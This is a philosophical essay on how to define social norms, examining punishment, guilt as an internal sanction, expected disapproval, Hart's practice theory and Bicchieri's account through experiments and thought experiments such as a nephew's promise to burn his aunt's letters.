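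Laboratory punishment may also be a poor guide to punishment elsewhere. Guala (2010), in *Reciprocity*, accepts that costly punishment raises cooperation in experiments but argues that evidence from ethnography and history does not support the wider claims theorists have based on it. Punishing someone in the Athens laboratory cost a token and carried no risk of a quarrel. According to *Human and nonhuman norms*, some theorists count only punishment by third parties as a sign of a norm. They could dismiss the whole game, since every player gains from the others' contributions and so none is a third party. But they would then also have to stop citing the punishment of free-riders in such games as evidence that sanctions sustain norms.

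### Enforcing a rule one privately rejects

In other groups, people do punish coherently, but some don't believe in the standard they enforce. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, gave 52 students three cups of non-alcoholic wine. Cups A and B held the same wine, and cup C held that wine mixed with vinegar. Before rating them, each student saw the ratings of four other tasters, all simulated by a computer. All four praised A and rated B far lower, mostly below the vinegar mixture. After the student's turn, a fifth simulated taster gave A and B the same high rating. Of the 51 students whose data survived, 27 had followed the group and rated B below A.

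The students then graded one another's skill as tasters. Those who had followed the group graded the dissenter below the other tasters when grading was public, and above them when it was anonymous. Students who had not followed the group graded the dissenter above the others in both cases. Willer and colleagues infer that the conformists punished the dissenter to show that their own ratings were sincere.

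They found much the same with 76 other students, who read a deliberately meaningless essay supposedly written by a Harvard philosopher. On a scale where an A was worth 4 points and a B was worth 3, students who rated the essay privately gave it an average of 1.56, while those who rated it publicly after four favourable ratings gave it 2.73. Students who had praised the essay marked its lone critic down in public, but in private they graded him about the same as everyone else.

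This kind of punishment can convince onlookers that the punisher is sincere. In a third experiment, 45 students guessed what someone who had praised the essay in public really thought of it. If he had also given a critic a low grade for competence, they guessed he had privately rated it 7.73 out of 10, compared with 6.31 if he hadn't. Someone who fears exposure as a doubter therefore has a reason to punish other doubters, which makes those doubters more afraid. In a computer model by Centola, Willer and Macy (2005), a very small fraction of true believers can start a cascade in which nearly everyone conforms and enforces conformity.

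These experiments have limits. Willer and colleagues point out that participants lost nothing by grading someone down, and that people usually think of norms as rules about what one should do, which a wine rating is not. In a pilot with 18 students, the simulated tasters praised the vinegar wine, and the students refused to go along. People may need to be somewhat unsure of their own judgement before they enforce a false one, at least when the pressure is this mild.

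Kim and Zuckerman Sivan (2017) add in *Faking It Is Hard to Do* that these experiments required people to judge one another, so nobody could stay silent. In their own experiments, online participants read about students discussing alcohol on campus. When the students had a reason to fake commitment, participants suspected a student of faking it if she went out of her way to condemn someone, but not if she did so when asked for her opinion. If doubters realise this, many will keep quiet, and false enforcement will be most common where people have to take a position, for example in a vote.

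A defender can say that a rule everyone enforces is a norm, whatever people privately think of it. This seems mostly right. Suppose students mock anyone who stays sober at a party, although most of them dislike heavy drinking. A newcomer who leaves early will face mockery the next day and may well apologise. The students demand conformity and accept such demands from others as legitimate. Each of them also takes the others' mockery to be sincere, whereas the shopkeepers in the racket knew their neighbours were only afraid of fire. The drinking rule is therefore a norm, though a bad one, and false enforcement is a poor counterexample to the claim that the definition is sufficient. It is better evidence that people can punish an act without disapproving of it.

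### Punishment can stabilise almost anything

The defence becomes less convincing if everyone knows that the others are pretending. Whether people would then keep punishing depends on what happens to those who stop. The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson developed the best-known model of this kind in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (1992). In such models, as at the bus stop, people do better if they leave the punishing to others. According to Henrich and Boyd (2001), punishers may spread at first if each gains more than they lose by punishing, but they can become only modestly common. If people also punish those who fail to punish, as Axelrod's metanorms require, everyone has a reason to punish.

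A simplified example shows why the rule hardly matters. Suppose that 20 villagers have a rule that everyone must wear a hat, which costs each of them 3 units of comfort. Each villager takes 1 unit from anyone who goes bareheaded, and from anyone who fails to punish. Someone who takes off her hat saves 3 units and loses 19. Someone who refuses to punish her saves a little effort and loses nearly as much. In general, if there are *n* villagers, each takes *s* from an offender, and following the rule costs *c*, it pays to follow it when

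(*n* − 1) *s* > *c*.

The benefit of wearing hats does not appear in this formula, so the rule would be just as stable if hats were useless or harmful. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* gives food taboos, clothing customs and female genital cutting as examples of practices that punishment can stabilise. It adds that competition between groups, not punishment, favours the rules that help a group. The later model in *Interaction between games give rise to the evolution of moral norms* uses a different mechanism and makes a stronger prediction, that harmful norms are as likely to evolve as beneficial ones.

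Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017), in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, tested the idea with a common fund that returned a total of 80 cents to the four group members for every dollar a player put in. Players contributed 0.7 units per round when they could not punish one another and 3.4 when they could, so the groups that could punish ended up poorer.

These players probably did have a norm. Abbink and colleagues showed the instructions to other people and paid them for predicting the most common judgement of each possible contribution. More than half called it very inappropriate to contribute nothing, and people disapproved even when the instructions didn't mention punishment. They may have carried over a norm of sharing from situations where sharing helps. So the experiment isn't an example of punishment without a norm, but it does support the claim that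 sanctions sustain norms, including wasteful ones. Among the 30 people who saw records of earlier games with punishment, those who saw more punishment more strongly condemned contributing nothing. They may have learned the norm from the penalties or from the contributions that went with them.

If the villagers' rule is stable in this way, a visitor can learn from the penalties what the village requires, but not what anyone approves of. Suppose he thinks it equally likely that the villagers approve of hats and that they all secretly hate them. A bareheaded villager will lose 19 units in either case, so seeing her punished doesn't change his odds, however often it happens. He would learn more from anonymous opinions, like the private grades in the wine experiment.

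Suppose the villagers all hate hats, and all know that the others do too. They keep punishing only because each expects the others to punish him if he stops. Hadfield and Weingast would presumably still call this a norm, because in their model norms are the output of this kind of equilibrium. But a villager who punished his neighbour would not think she had done anything wrong, and if she asked him why he did it, he could only mention the danger to himself. The case is like the protection racket, but without a gang, and it is a true sufficiency counterexample to definitions that require only a shared pattern of punishment. Real examples may be rare, because people who all know that they want to be rid of a rule need only agree on a day to stop.

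## Is guilt a sanction?

The villagers who secretly hate hats wear them only because their neighbours would punish them if they stopped. Other people follow a rule even when nobody could find out that they had broken it. Suppose a man promises his dying aunt that he will burn a box of letters unread. After she dies, nobody else knows that the box exists. He is curious about her life, and a dealer would pay £500 for one of the signatures, but he burns the letters unread. He seems to have followed a norm of keeping promises, although nobody could have punished him or even thought badly of him for breaking it.

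Defenders of sanction-based definitions can reply that he would have punished himself with guilt if he had read the letters, and guilt can be worse than a fine. On this view, he faced an *internal sanction*, a penalty that a person imposes on himself for breaking a rule.

Guilt is easy to confuse with fear of exposure and with shame. If the nephew reads the letters and fears exposure, he can relax once he has burned them and nobody can prove anything. Shame concerns how he looks, or would look, to other people. Guilt is the feeling that he has wronged his aunt, and he can feel it even if he is certain that nobody will ever know. The line between guilt and shame is not sharp. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom (2005) first attributes shame to being observed and guilt to a person's own motivation, but later in the same book lists both as internal costs. People can also feel shame when they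 are alone. Gächter and colleagues found that their anonymous participants were more likely to wait at the red light if they were prone to shame.

*Guilt in Games* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg 2006) gives an example in which guilt and the fear of blame lead to different choices. Cleo has $2 and expects to keep it. Ann and Bob decide at the same time whether to steal from her, and a lone thief gets the whole $2. Suppose Ann suffers guilt worth $1.50 for every dollar she costs Cleo. Stealing would gain her $2 but cause her guilt worth $3, so she doesn't steal. Now suppose Ann minds only Cleo's blame. Cleo would know that the money was gone but not who took it. If she suspected Ann and Bob equally, her blame would be only as bad for Ann as losing $1.50, so Ann would steal. Nobody could blame the nephew, so fear of blame can't explain why he burned the letters.

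### Punishment by conscience

The idea that conscience punishes people is old. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill held that we call an act wrong only if we mean that a person ought to be punished for it, by law, by other people's opinion or, failing those, by "the reproaches of his own conscience". In an earlier chapter he divided sanctions into external and internal ones. The external sanctions are the hope of favour and the fear of displeasure, from other people or from God. The internal sanction is the pain that follows a breach of duty. In people with a good moral education, this pain can be so strong that they shrink from serious wrongdoing as if it were impossible.

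Mill's remark about wrongness helps the sanction theorist less than it seems to, because Mill says that a wrongdoer ought to be punished, not that anyone will punish him. If the nephew read the letters and felt nothing, Mill could still say that his conscience ought to have reproached him. The remark also handles the gunman case, since a victim who keeps her wallet does not deserve to be shot. But this relies on a judgement about who deserves punishment, and sanction-based definitions were supposed to replace such judgements with facts about how people respond.

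The earlier chapter is closer to what the sanction theorist needs, because there the sanction is an actual feeling. Mill wrote that the binding force of duty consists in a mass of feeling, which a person must break through to do wrong and will probably experience afterwards as remorse. He accepted that this sanction has no hold on people who lack the feeling. That is plainly true as a claim about motives, but if being bound by a norm meant having this feeling, a callous nephew would not be bound by his promise, although he is just the sort of person others would criticise for breaking it.

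Sue Crawford and Ostrom, in *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995), put internal costs into algebra. They add a "delta parameter" to a person's payoff to represent what she gains by obeying a prescription or loses by breaking it. Ostrom's later book illustrates this with a household that can either trade for its neighbour's goods or snatch them. If it has a norm against snatching, its utility from doing so is

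*u* = *π* − *δ*,

where *π* is the value of what it gets and *δ* is the cost of breaking the norm. Snatching brings five units more than trading, so the household trades only if *δ* is greater than five. If the neighbour has good reason to believe that it is, she puts her goods out and both households gain. The cost can come from inside, from outside or from both. A household that would suffer four units of guilt and two of shame from gossip will trade, although neither feeling would be enough by itself.

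This algebra explains the nephew's choice well enough, if the loss to him from breaking his promise would have outweighed £500 and the satisfaction of his curiosity. But Crawford and Ostrom define a norm as a prescription that a person holds about what she must, may or must not do, and *δ* only represents its effect on her payoffs. They reserve sanctions for *rules*, which include an "or else". The group must have chosen this penalty collectively, and further rules or norms must provide for people to impose it and watch for violations. An office sign with a request to clean the microwave expresses only a norm, because it specifies no penalty, although someone who leaves soup in the microwave may feel guilty and get unfriendly looks.

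Guilt can make people comply, as punishment does, without being a kind of punishment. Ayres, Bankman and Hemel (2025), in *The Law and Economics of Guilt and Shame*, argue that the prospect of guilt and shame deters people from breaking laws and so saves the state some of the cost of enforcement. *The whip and the Bible* (2021) similarly contrasts punishment with internalisation, which it models as a loss of utility for people who fail in their duty. These claims about what makes people comply may well be right, but they don't show that guilt is a sanction.

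### Does everything become a sanction?

If guilt counts as a sanction, it is hard to say why other bad feelings don't. The nephew might have burned the letters out of love for his aunt, or because he takes pride in being reliable, or because unfinished tasks bother him. Given any of these motives, not burning them would have left him with grief, lost pride or irritation. If all such feelings are sanctions, every act of compliance has a sanction behind it by definition, and no case could count against the theory.

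The algebra makes this mistake easy. A theorist who sees the nephew turn down £500 can infer that his guilt outweighed the money. She would have inferred the opposite if he had sold the letters, so no choice of his could have proved her wrong. Ostrom criticises researchers who explain any puzzling behaviour after the event by saying that people must have been following some norm. She wants theorists to specify how large the internal costs are, not only that they exist.

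One can avoid the problem by measuring guilt separately, for example by whether people report feeling guilty, confess when they don't need to, or try to make amends. If the nephew has cheerfully broken other promises, guilt probably didn't stop him this time. Such evidence makes the theory testable, but the test is difficult because a person who does the decent thing to avoid guilt will not feel any, as Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2020) point out in *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory*. An observer has to work out what she would have felt if she had acted differently, much as with a threat that nobody has to carry out.

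Even a reliable measure of guilt would pick out more than social norms. People feel guilty about missing a run or breaking a diet that matters to nobody else. According to *Internal Sanctions in Mill's Moral Psychology* (2009), Mill recognised that internal sanctions motivate people to improve their characters as well as to do their duty. Bašić and Verrina (2020), in *Personal norms — and not only social norms — shape economic behavior*, found that people's own standards help predict what they do in several economic games, in addition to social norms and money. To exclude private standards, a sanction theorist could require that most of the group feel guilty about the same thing. But suppose everyone in a town feels guilty about sleeping late, and nobody thinks it is their business when other people get up. Their shared guilt would meet this requirement, but it doesn't seem to be a social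 norm.

Treating guilt as a sanction also gives up much of the definition's appeal, because observers can't count feelings of guilt as they can count glares.

### Which comes first, guilt or the rule?

Suppose the nephew burns the letters and later learns they were worth £50,000. He may feel terrible, and worse than if he had read them. But he would call this feeling regret, not guilt, because he doesn't think he did anything wrong. Whether a painful feeling is guilt apparently depends on the belief that goes with it, not on how much it hurts.

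If that is right, defining norms by guilt is circular. Mill describes the internal sanction as a pain "attendant on violation of duty", so we have to know what someone's duties are, or what he takes them to be, before we can tell which of his pains are sanctions. If we then define a norm as whatever people feel this pain about breaking, we are saying that a norm is whatever people feel bad about because they have broken a norm.

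The definition is a little less circular than this suggests, because guilt requires only that a person *believes* he did wrong, and he may be mistaken. A theorist could therefore say that a group has a norm when its members share such beliefs and feel bad when they act against them. This definition is reasonable and fits the imaginary Moldovans who all feel guilty about what they do in the pool. But it depends mostly on their beliefs. If a drug took away the Moldovans' guilty feelings but not their beliefs, they would still criticise themselves and one another, and it would be odd to say that the norm had vanished.

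A sanction theorist who treats the pain of guilt as the sanction has to describe that pain without mentioning wrongness. One option is to call it conditioned anxiety. Parents scold a child for breaking promises until the thought of breaking one makes him uneasy, and he still feels uneasy as an adult, when they can no longer scold him. Mill thought that moral feelings are acquired, and that external sanctions and early impressions can train conscience in almost any direction, however absurd. Conditioning plausibly accounts for much guilt, and it would explain why the nephew's conscience works when he is alone.

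But anxiety of this kind also occurs where there is no norm. After the police arrest the gang behind the protection racket, a shopkeeper may still feel sick with worry on the first Friday that he keeps his money, although he doesn't think he is wronging anyone. His anxiety is conditioned, but he doesn't feel guilty or feel any need to apologise. Mill expected artificial associations to weaken as people reflected on them. He thought the feeling of duty would last only because it also rests on a natural desire to live in unity with other people.

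Conditioning also has trouble explaining why the nephew feels uneasy about this particular act. Nobody ever scolded him for leaving a box of letters unburned. To feel uneasy about it, he has to see it as breaking a promise, so he must already understand the rule that promises should be kept.

A better proposal is that guilt is other people's disapproval, which a person has learned to apply to himself. Ellingsen and Mohlin build a model on this idea, in which groups such as a nation, a profession or a family establish shared values. Individuals internalise the group's moral judgement and take it into account even when there are no observers, rewards or penalties. This proposal can deal with a new situation, because the nephew can ask himself what people would think if they knew. It also explains why guilt varies between societies, and it connects guilt to a group, unlike private scruples.

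The proposal still doesn't remove the circularity. The nephew won't feel guilty when he imagines the disapproval of a cousin who thinks only a fool would burn valuable letters. Imagined disapproval produces guilt only if he thinks it justified. Besides, morally disapproving of someone already involves judging that he has done wrong, so the proposal moves the judgement from the nephew to the people whose attitudes he has absorbed. It may be right about how people internalise norms, but it doesn't reduce norms to painful feelings.

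### Guilt as letting someone down

Economists have a description of guilt that avoids talk of wrongness altogether. In the theory of *simple guilt*, a person feels guilty when someone gets less than he expected to. Battigalli and Dufwenberg illustrate it with a taxi passenger in a foreign city who will never see the driver again. If she has *M* dollars, leaves a tip of *t*, and the driver expects *τ*, her utility is

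*u* = (*M* − *t*) − *θ* · max(*τ* − *t*, 0).

The first part is the money she keeps. The second is her guilt, which is how much less the driver gets than he expected, multiplied by her sensitivity to guilt, *θ*. She feels none if he gets at least what he expected. Suppose she has $20 and he expects $5.

| Tip | Utility if her sensitivity is 2 | Utility if her sensitivity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20 − 10 = 10 | 20 − 2.5 = 17.5 |
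| $3 | 17 − 4 = 13 | 17 − 1 = 16 |
| $5 | 15 − 0 = 15 | 15 − 0 = 15 |
| $8 | 12 − 0 = 12 | 12 − 0 = 12 |

The sensitive passenger leaves $5 and the other leaves nothing. In general, a passenger whose *θ* is above 1 gives what she thinks the driver expects, because the guilt from holding back each dollar outweighs the dollar she keeps.

This formula contains no rule. Suppose the city's custom is to tip $5, but this driver is new and expects nothing. The sensitive passenger can leave without tipping and feel no guilt, although she has broken the custom. If he instead expects all $20, she will hand it over, although no custom requires that. Battigalli and Dufwenberg admit that a real passenger might find such a driver obnoxious and enjoy giving him nothing. They left out the difference between reasonable and unreasonable expectations to keep the model simple. The obvious way to restore that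 difference is to count only what the driver has a right to expect, but what he has a right to expect depends on the norm.

Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg (2013) apply the model to Uri Gneezy's experiments on lying. In two of his treatments, a player could gain $1 if another player believed her lie. The other player then lost $1 in the first treatment and $10 in the second. If he expected the better outcome and her sensitivity to guilt is 0.5, her guilt is equivalent to losing 50 cents in the first treatment and $5 in the second, so she lies only in the first. A rule against lying would forbid both lies equally. The theory also allows for people who lie without feeling guilty. Battigalli and colleagues quote a poker player who never lies outside the game but sees no harm in lying about the hand he has just played. An explanation at least as simple is that poker players have no norm against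 such lies.

The model does not fit the nephew easily. His aunt expected him to burn the letters, and her death does not change that. But guilt in the model depends on how much less the other person gets, and because she is dead, she gets nothing whether or not he burns them. If we say that she gets what she wanted when the letters burn, then letting her down just means breaking the promise.

### Promises in the laboratory

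Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg tested guilt aversion in 2006 with a two-player game. If player A stays out, both players get $5. If A goes in, player B can keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or she can give up $4 of that, keeping $10, and roll a die that gives A $12 five times out of six.

Suppose that B's sensitivity to guilt is 0.8 and that A expected to get $7.50. If B keeps the $14, she is certain to let A down by $7.50, but if she rolls, the chance of this is only one in six. Rolling therefore spares her guilt equivalent to 0.8 × 7.50 × 5/6 = $5, which is more than the $4 it costs. If A had expected only $5, rolling would spare her only $3.33 of guilt, so she would keep the money. If B promises to roll, A expects more, and B knows this, so she would feel more guilt if she broke the promise. Charness and Dufwenberg found that promises increased trust and cooperation. Even without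 messages, the B players who rolled guessed on average that A had expected 54.2 per cent of B players to roll, while those who kept the money guessed 39.6 per cent.

In *Testing Guilt Aversion* (2007; journal version 2010), Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues suspected that generosity caused these guesses, rather than the reverse. People tend to assume that others think as they do, so a player who intends to roll may assume that everyone expects it. The researchers therefore asked recipients what they expected, without telling them that anyone else would see their answers, and showed each answer to the player who was about to decide.

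| What the decision-maker could do | Pairs | Correlation between the recipient's expectation and the decision-maker's generosity |
|---|---|---|
| Share 120 Swedish kronor with a stranger | 84 | −0.075 |
| Return part of 250 Norwegian kroner to someone who had sent 50 | 88 | 0.085 |
| Roll the die or keep the money | 44 | −0.071 |

None of these correlations differs significantly from zero. In the die game, the recipients whose partners rolled had expected slightly less than the others, 41.6 per cent against 45.7. Ellingsen and colleagues conclude that if Scandinavian students are averse to guilt, the effect is small. The samples are too small to exclude a modest effect, since the second result is compatible with a true correlation of nearly 0.3. Selfishness alone does not explain the choices, however, since almost two thirds of the decision-makers in the first game gave something and nearly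 a fifth gave exactly half, with no visible connection to what the recipient expected. Some may have been following a rule about fair shares.

Later research on promises has found more support for guilt aversion. When experimenters varied what the recipient of a promise expected, people who had made the promise behaved more generously if they thought more was expected of them. The players in Ellingsen and colleagues' experiments had promised nothing, which may be why they ignored the expectations they were shown. An expectation probably causes guilt mainly when a person has invited it, or when the other person is entitled to it for some other reason. If so, the experiments support the nephew's view that his aunt's expectation mattered because he had given her his word, and that a stranger who merely hoped he would burn the letters would have had no such claim on him.

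### Blame and blameworthiness

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith distinguished people's dread of being blamed from their dread of being blameworthy, which means being "the natural and proper object of blame" even if nobody ever blames them. Smith thought people judge whether they deserve blame by imagining how a fair-minded and well-informed onlooker, the *impartial spectator*, would see their conduct.

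A person can be blamed without being blameworthy, and vice versa. If the nephew burns the letters and a cousin wrongly accuses him of reading them, he is blamed undeservedly. He may be hurt, and even ashamed, but he has nothing to feel guilty about. If he reads them in secret, he deserves blame that he will never get.

The spectator is imaginary and can't do anything to the nephew, who can only work out the verdict by asking what he owed his aunt. This makes it hard to count the spectator's disapproval as one more sanction, as a sanction theorist might. The nephew also isn't simply trying to avoid a bad feeling. Suppose he could take a pill that would let him read the letters and sell the signature without ever feeling guilty. If guilt were only a penalty, he would have good reason to take it. But someone who cares about keeping his promise would refuse, because the pill would stop him from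 minding what he had done without making it any less wrong.

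## Does expected disapproval do better, and what could replace it?

Since guilt can't show that every norm rests on a penalty, another option is to define norms by other people's opinions, as Pettit does. On this approach, a norm exists where people expect others to think badly of them for breaking a rule, whether or not anyone responds. This covers many norms that nobody enforces. Someone who walks past a colleague in silence expects her to think him rude, even if he is almost sure that she won't rebuke him. It also covers the frightened tenants' rule that a landlord ought to knock, because the tenants still think badly of him when he doesn't. The guest alone with the diary is a harder case because nobody will find out what she does, though she knows what her host would think if he caught her.

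Defining norms by expected disapproval also excludes some cases that definitions by punishment include. A robbery victim doesn't expect anyone to think worse of her for keeping her wallet. The villagers who all know that everybody hates hats expect their neighbours to punish them for going bareheaded but not to disapprove, so this definition correctly implies that they have no norm of wearing hats.

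### Disapproval when nobody has broken a rule

People also think badly of one another for things that break no norm. A goalkeeper who lets a gentle shot roll between his legs in front of 40,000 people expects most of them to think badly of him. Pettit's three conditions seem to hold. Goalkeepers nearly always stop gentle shots, they expect to look foolish if they don't, and this expectation helps keep them alert. But a goalkeeper who makes this mistake hasn't broken a norm, though he would have if he had taken a bribe to let the ball in.

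A defender can limit norms to actions people control, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does. That deals with the slip, but not with bad taste, because people choose how to decorate their houses. Imagine two streets where nobody puts plastic flowers in the front garden, partly because the neighbours would think them hideous. In Elm Street, the neighbours would complain to anyone who put them out, and that person would either apologise or claim to be entitled to do it. In Oak Street, the neighbours would laugh at the flowers but would be puzzled by an apology. Residents of both streets expect their neighbours to think badly of anyone who puts out plastic flowers, yet only Elm Street seems to have a norm. Dietrich and Spiekermann make a similar point about clothes. If everyone wants everyone to dress properly and tells the others so, but they all reject any obligation to do it, they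 arguably have no norm of dressing properly.

Disapproval may also come from people whose opinions don't determine what the group requires. A mixed-race couple who walk past a bigoted neighbour expect him to disapprove, but if nobody else in town minds, the town has no norm against mixed couples. Pettit's definition handles this case because it requires almost everyone to expect a bad reputation, and one bigot can't give anyone a bad reputation. If most of the town were bigots, it might well have such a norm, even though the norm would be wicked.

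A town that looks down on sewer workers is a harder case. Nearly everyone avoids the job, partly because of what others would think. But the residents want somebody to do it, and none of them thinks the workers are doing anything wrong. The workers can expect contempt from almost everyone they meet, even though they have broken none of the town's rules.

### Misjudging what others think

People can misjudge how much others disapprove, and a whole group can make the same mistake. In what psychologists call *pluralistic ignorance*, people behave alike in public and privately doubt what they are doing, but each assumes that the others have no doubts.

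Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller studied this on a university campus in 1993, and Schroeder and Prentice (1998) describe the results in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*. Students from all four years rated themselves as less comfortable with drinking on campus than both the average student and their own friends. If they answered honestly, they were wrong as a group, because students can't on average be less comfortable than the average student. They also overestimated how uniform their peers' support for drinking was. Over time, male students' attitudes moved towards what they wrongly took to be the average view. Both men and women who believed their views differed from the average student's showed signs of alienation from their peers and the university.

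An earlier survey by Wesley Perkins and Alan Berkowitz found a similar gap. They gave students five statements about drinking and asked which best matched their own feelings and which best matched the general attitude on campus. For their own feelings, almost two thirds chose the statement that getting drunk occasionally is fine if it doesn't interfere with grades or responsibilities. Fewer than 20 per cent chose either of the two more permissive statements for themselves, but over 60 per cent thought that one of those two described the campus.

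These surveys measured how people felt about drinking, not what they thought of students who stayed sober. They are therefore more direct evidence that students overestimated approval of drinking than that students expected disapproval for refusing a drink.

Schroeder and Prentice tested what happens when students learn of the mistake. They invited new students at Princeton to discuss alcohol with the other members of their residential group, and 452 attended. Some groups discussed the evidence that students misjudge one another's views, and others discussed how to drink responsibly. When Schroeder and Prentice questioned some of the participants again four to six months later, those who had discussed the misjudgements reported drinking significantly less than the others. They may have concluded that the campus norm allowed less drinking than they had supposed, or they may have felt less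 pressure to meet it. Further results favoured the second explanation. The evidence is limited, since students reported their own drinking and the study had no group without a discussion. But it supports the causal claim that people's beliefs about one another's opinions help to sustain norms.

Whether the campus had a norm depends on which attitudes the definition uses. If expected opinions are enough, the students had a drinking norm, and learning the facts weakened it. If most students must actually hold the attitude, they may only have believed they had a norm. Bicchieri gives a starker example in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society* (2006). Suppose most women in a community dislike wearing a veil and don't think anyone ought to wear one, except to avoid trouble. Each sees the others veiled, takes this as a sign of deep religious conviction,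 and infers that they expect the same of her. Everyone complies while secretly feeling like a deviant. It would be strange to say these women have no norm of wearing the veil, so a definition by expected disapproval gives the more natural answer here.

A person can also expect disapproval without minding it. The young mother in Bicchieri's example may defer to her mother-in-law without fearing her anger. Similarly, a Roman who is flying home from London this afternoon may not care what the people at a bus stop think of him, but still join the queue because he can tell from their likely disapproval that queuing is the rule, and he wants to respect it.

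### Disapproval for breaking the rule

Some people follow a norm without expecting anyone to mind if they break it. Suppose the religious community whose members never reproach anyone for failing to greet them also forgive every lapse at once and think no less of the person who forgot. If they still teach the rule and apologise for lapses, they seem to have a norm of greeting, although none of them expects disapproval for breaking it.

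A defender of the definition can answer that people in the community do disapprove, because they judge that the forgetful person should have said good morning. This weaker sense of "disapproval" lets the definition include the community's norm, but the judgement already relies on a rule. If disapproval instead means thinking worse of someone, the definition misses the norm.

The goalkeeper and the plastic flowers raise the same problem, but in these cases people expect disapproval where there is no norm. To exclude them, the defender has to say that people must expect disapproval *for breaking a rule*, not for clumsiness or bad taste. But if that rule is the group's norm, the definition is circular, because it says that a norm exists where people expect others to disapprove of them for breaking the norm. Defining norms by guilt led to the same difficulty.

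A theorist can avoid the circle by defining social norms in terms of judgements about what one ought to do, because someone can judge that one ought not to push in without first believing that a social norm forbids it. Gaus reports an example from Brennan and his colleagues' book, the custom among Oxford dons of passing the port to the left. Each don thinks that one ought to pass it that way, partly because it is "the done thing". His judgement refers to what people do, not to a norm, so it can help to explain what the norm consists in. But this definition replaces expected disapproval with people's judgements, and the disapproval becomes a usual consequence of them.

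Lawless raises a different problem, which is that some norms permit or enable people to do things, so there may be nothing to disapprove of. In many queues, you can ask the person behind you to keep your place while you leave for a minute, and nobody thinks badly of you if you never do. A defender of the definition can restate the norm as a requirement on the other people in the queue, who have to let you back in and can expect disapproval if they refuse. Lawless objects, following Hart, that this arbitrarily treats people with duties as more important than people with powers. The restatement probably saves the definition from outright refutation, since the power to keep your place would mean little if others could ignore it. Most rival definitions need the same restatement, because they also focus on what people must and must not do.

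### Conduct and acceptance

Under Hart's alternative, the *practice theory*, a group has a social rule when most of its members regularly act as the rule requires and take the internal point of view towards it, using it as a standard for themselves and others. In *Social Rules and Legal Theory*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1972) illustrates this with a congregation whose men take off their hats before entering church, mention "the rule" when somebody asks why, and criticise anyone who forgets. The shopkeepers who pay the gang out of fear show the regular behaviour but don't take the internal point of view.

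This theory avoids several problems with expected disapproval. For example, people who laugh at a neighbour's plastic flowers aren't applying a standard they expect him to accept. The theory also requires an attitude with observable signs, since people can be heard citing a rule, criticising those who break it and apologising for breaking it themselves. Observers still have to interpret what they hear, because frightened people may imitate all of this.

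Dworkin objected that people assert rules no one practises. A vegetarian may say that there is a fundamental moral rule against killing animals for food, though she knows that hardly anyone else recognises it. She means that people already have a duty not to kill animals, and she cites that duty as a reason for society to adopt the rule. Her claim is a counterexample to Hart's theory as an account of every duty, but not as an account of social norms, because she would agree that her rule isn't a social norm.

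A related objection concerns rules that people do practise. Most members of a community may refrain from lying and condemn those who lie, yet believe that lying would be wrong even if everybody did it. Dworkin calls this *concurrent* morality, because people agree on the rule without counting their agreement among the reasons for it. The hat rule belongs to *conventional* morality, because the churchgoers think there would be no duty to take off one's hat without the practice. So citing a rule doesn't always mean citing a practice. But a sociologist can still report that the community has a norm against lying, whatever its members believe ultimately justifies it.

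Dworkin's example of babies' bonnets is a stronger counterexample. Suppose half the churchgoers believe that baby boys must have their bonnets taken off in church, and the other half disagree. Everyone knows how everyone behaves and what everyone thinks, so no further fact about the practice could settle the dispute. Yet both sides argue about what "the rule" requires, as if there were a right answer. Dworkin concludes that a practice helps to *justify* a rule but does not constitute it. Where men customarily take off their hats, keeping one on gives offence, which is a good reason to think that one ought to take it off. The rule that the practice justifies may cover more or fewer cases than the practice does.

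This describes the churchgoers' argument better than Hart's theory does. But it is less useful to a researcher listing a group's norms, because she would have to decide what the practice justifies before she could say which norms exist. She can instead report that the congregation has a norm for grown men and is divided about babies. According to *In Defense of Hart's Supposedly Refuted Theory of Rules*, the practice theory is widely, though not universally, regarded as a failure. Much of the criticism concerns whether a practice can explain real authority, which a description of social norms doesn't have to do.

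The biggest drawback of Hart's theory for social norms may be that, under it, a rule exists only if people conform. The imaginary Moldovans would then have no rule about public pools, because they all secretly do what they condemn.

### Preferences that depend on other people

Bicchieri does not require people to conform to a social norm for it to exist. Her 2006 definition, like the 2017 one, rests on people's preference for following a rule, which depends on their beliefs about what others do and expect. It adds that the rule must be for a type of situation in which people's interests partly conflict but everyone could gain by cooperating. A large enough part of the population must have the preference and know that the rule exists and applies. The prospect of sanctions matters only to some of these people, and *The Rules We Live By* allows that a social norm "may not be enforced at all".

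Bicchieri's definition doesn't say how many people are "enough" for a norm to exist or to be followed, so it has a threshold problem similar to the one Gibbs found in definitions by probable punishment. Suppose 700 of a town's 1,000 commuters would prefer to queue if they believed that most others queued and thought people ought to. If 700 is enough, the town has a queueing norm. If only 200 of them currently believe these things about the others, and 200 is too few, the norm exists but the town doesn't follow it.

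The difference between having a norm and following it helps explain the Ik's behavior. Besides hunting alone, they mended leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help and oblige them to return it. Bicchieri says they had a norm of reciprocity and arranged their lives so that it seldom applied.

The definition also excludes the racket, because the shopkeepers don't believe that other people think they ought to pay. The case of the nephew who burns his aunt's letters is less clear. Bicchieri thinks that guilt and shame reinforce conformity to a social norm but are never the sole reason for it. If the nephew would keep his promise even if he believed that nobody else kept theirs and that nobody expected him to, he is following a moral or personal rule, not a social norm in her sense. Two people could therefore burn letters in identical circumstances and both say "I promised", although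 only one was following a social norm.

This kind of attitude is hard to observe because a preference that depends on other people's behaviour shows only when that behaviour, or the person's beliefs about it, changes. Someone who has always told the truth may not know what she would do among habitual liars until she is among them. Experimenters can vary such beliefs, which someone who only watches a stable community can't do. Gächter and colleagues, for example, told participants how many others disapproved of jumping the light.

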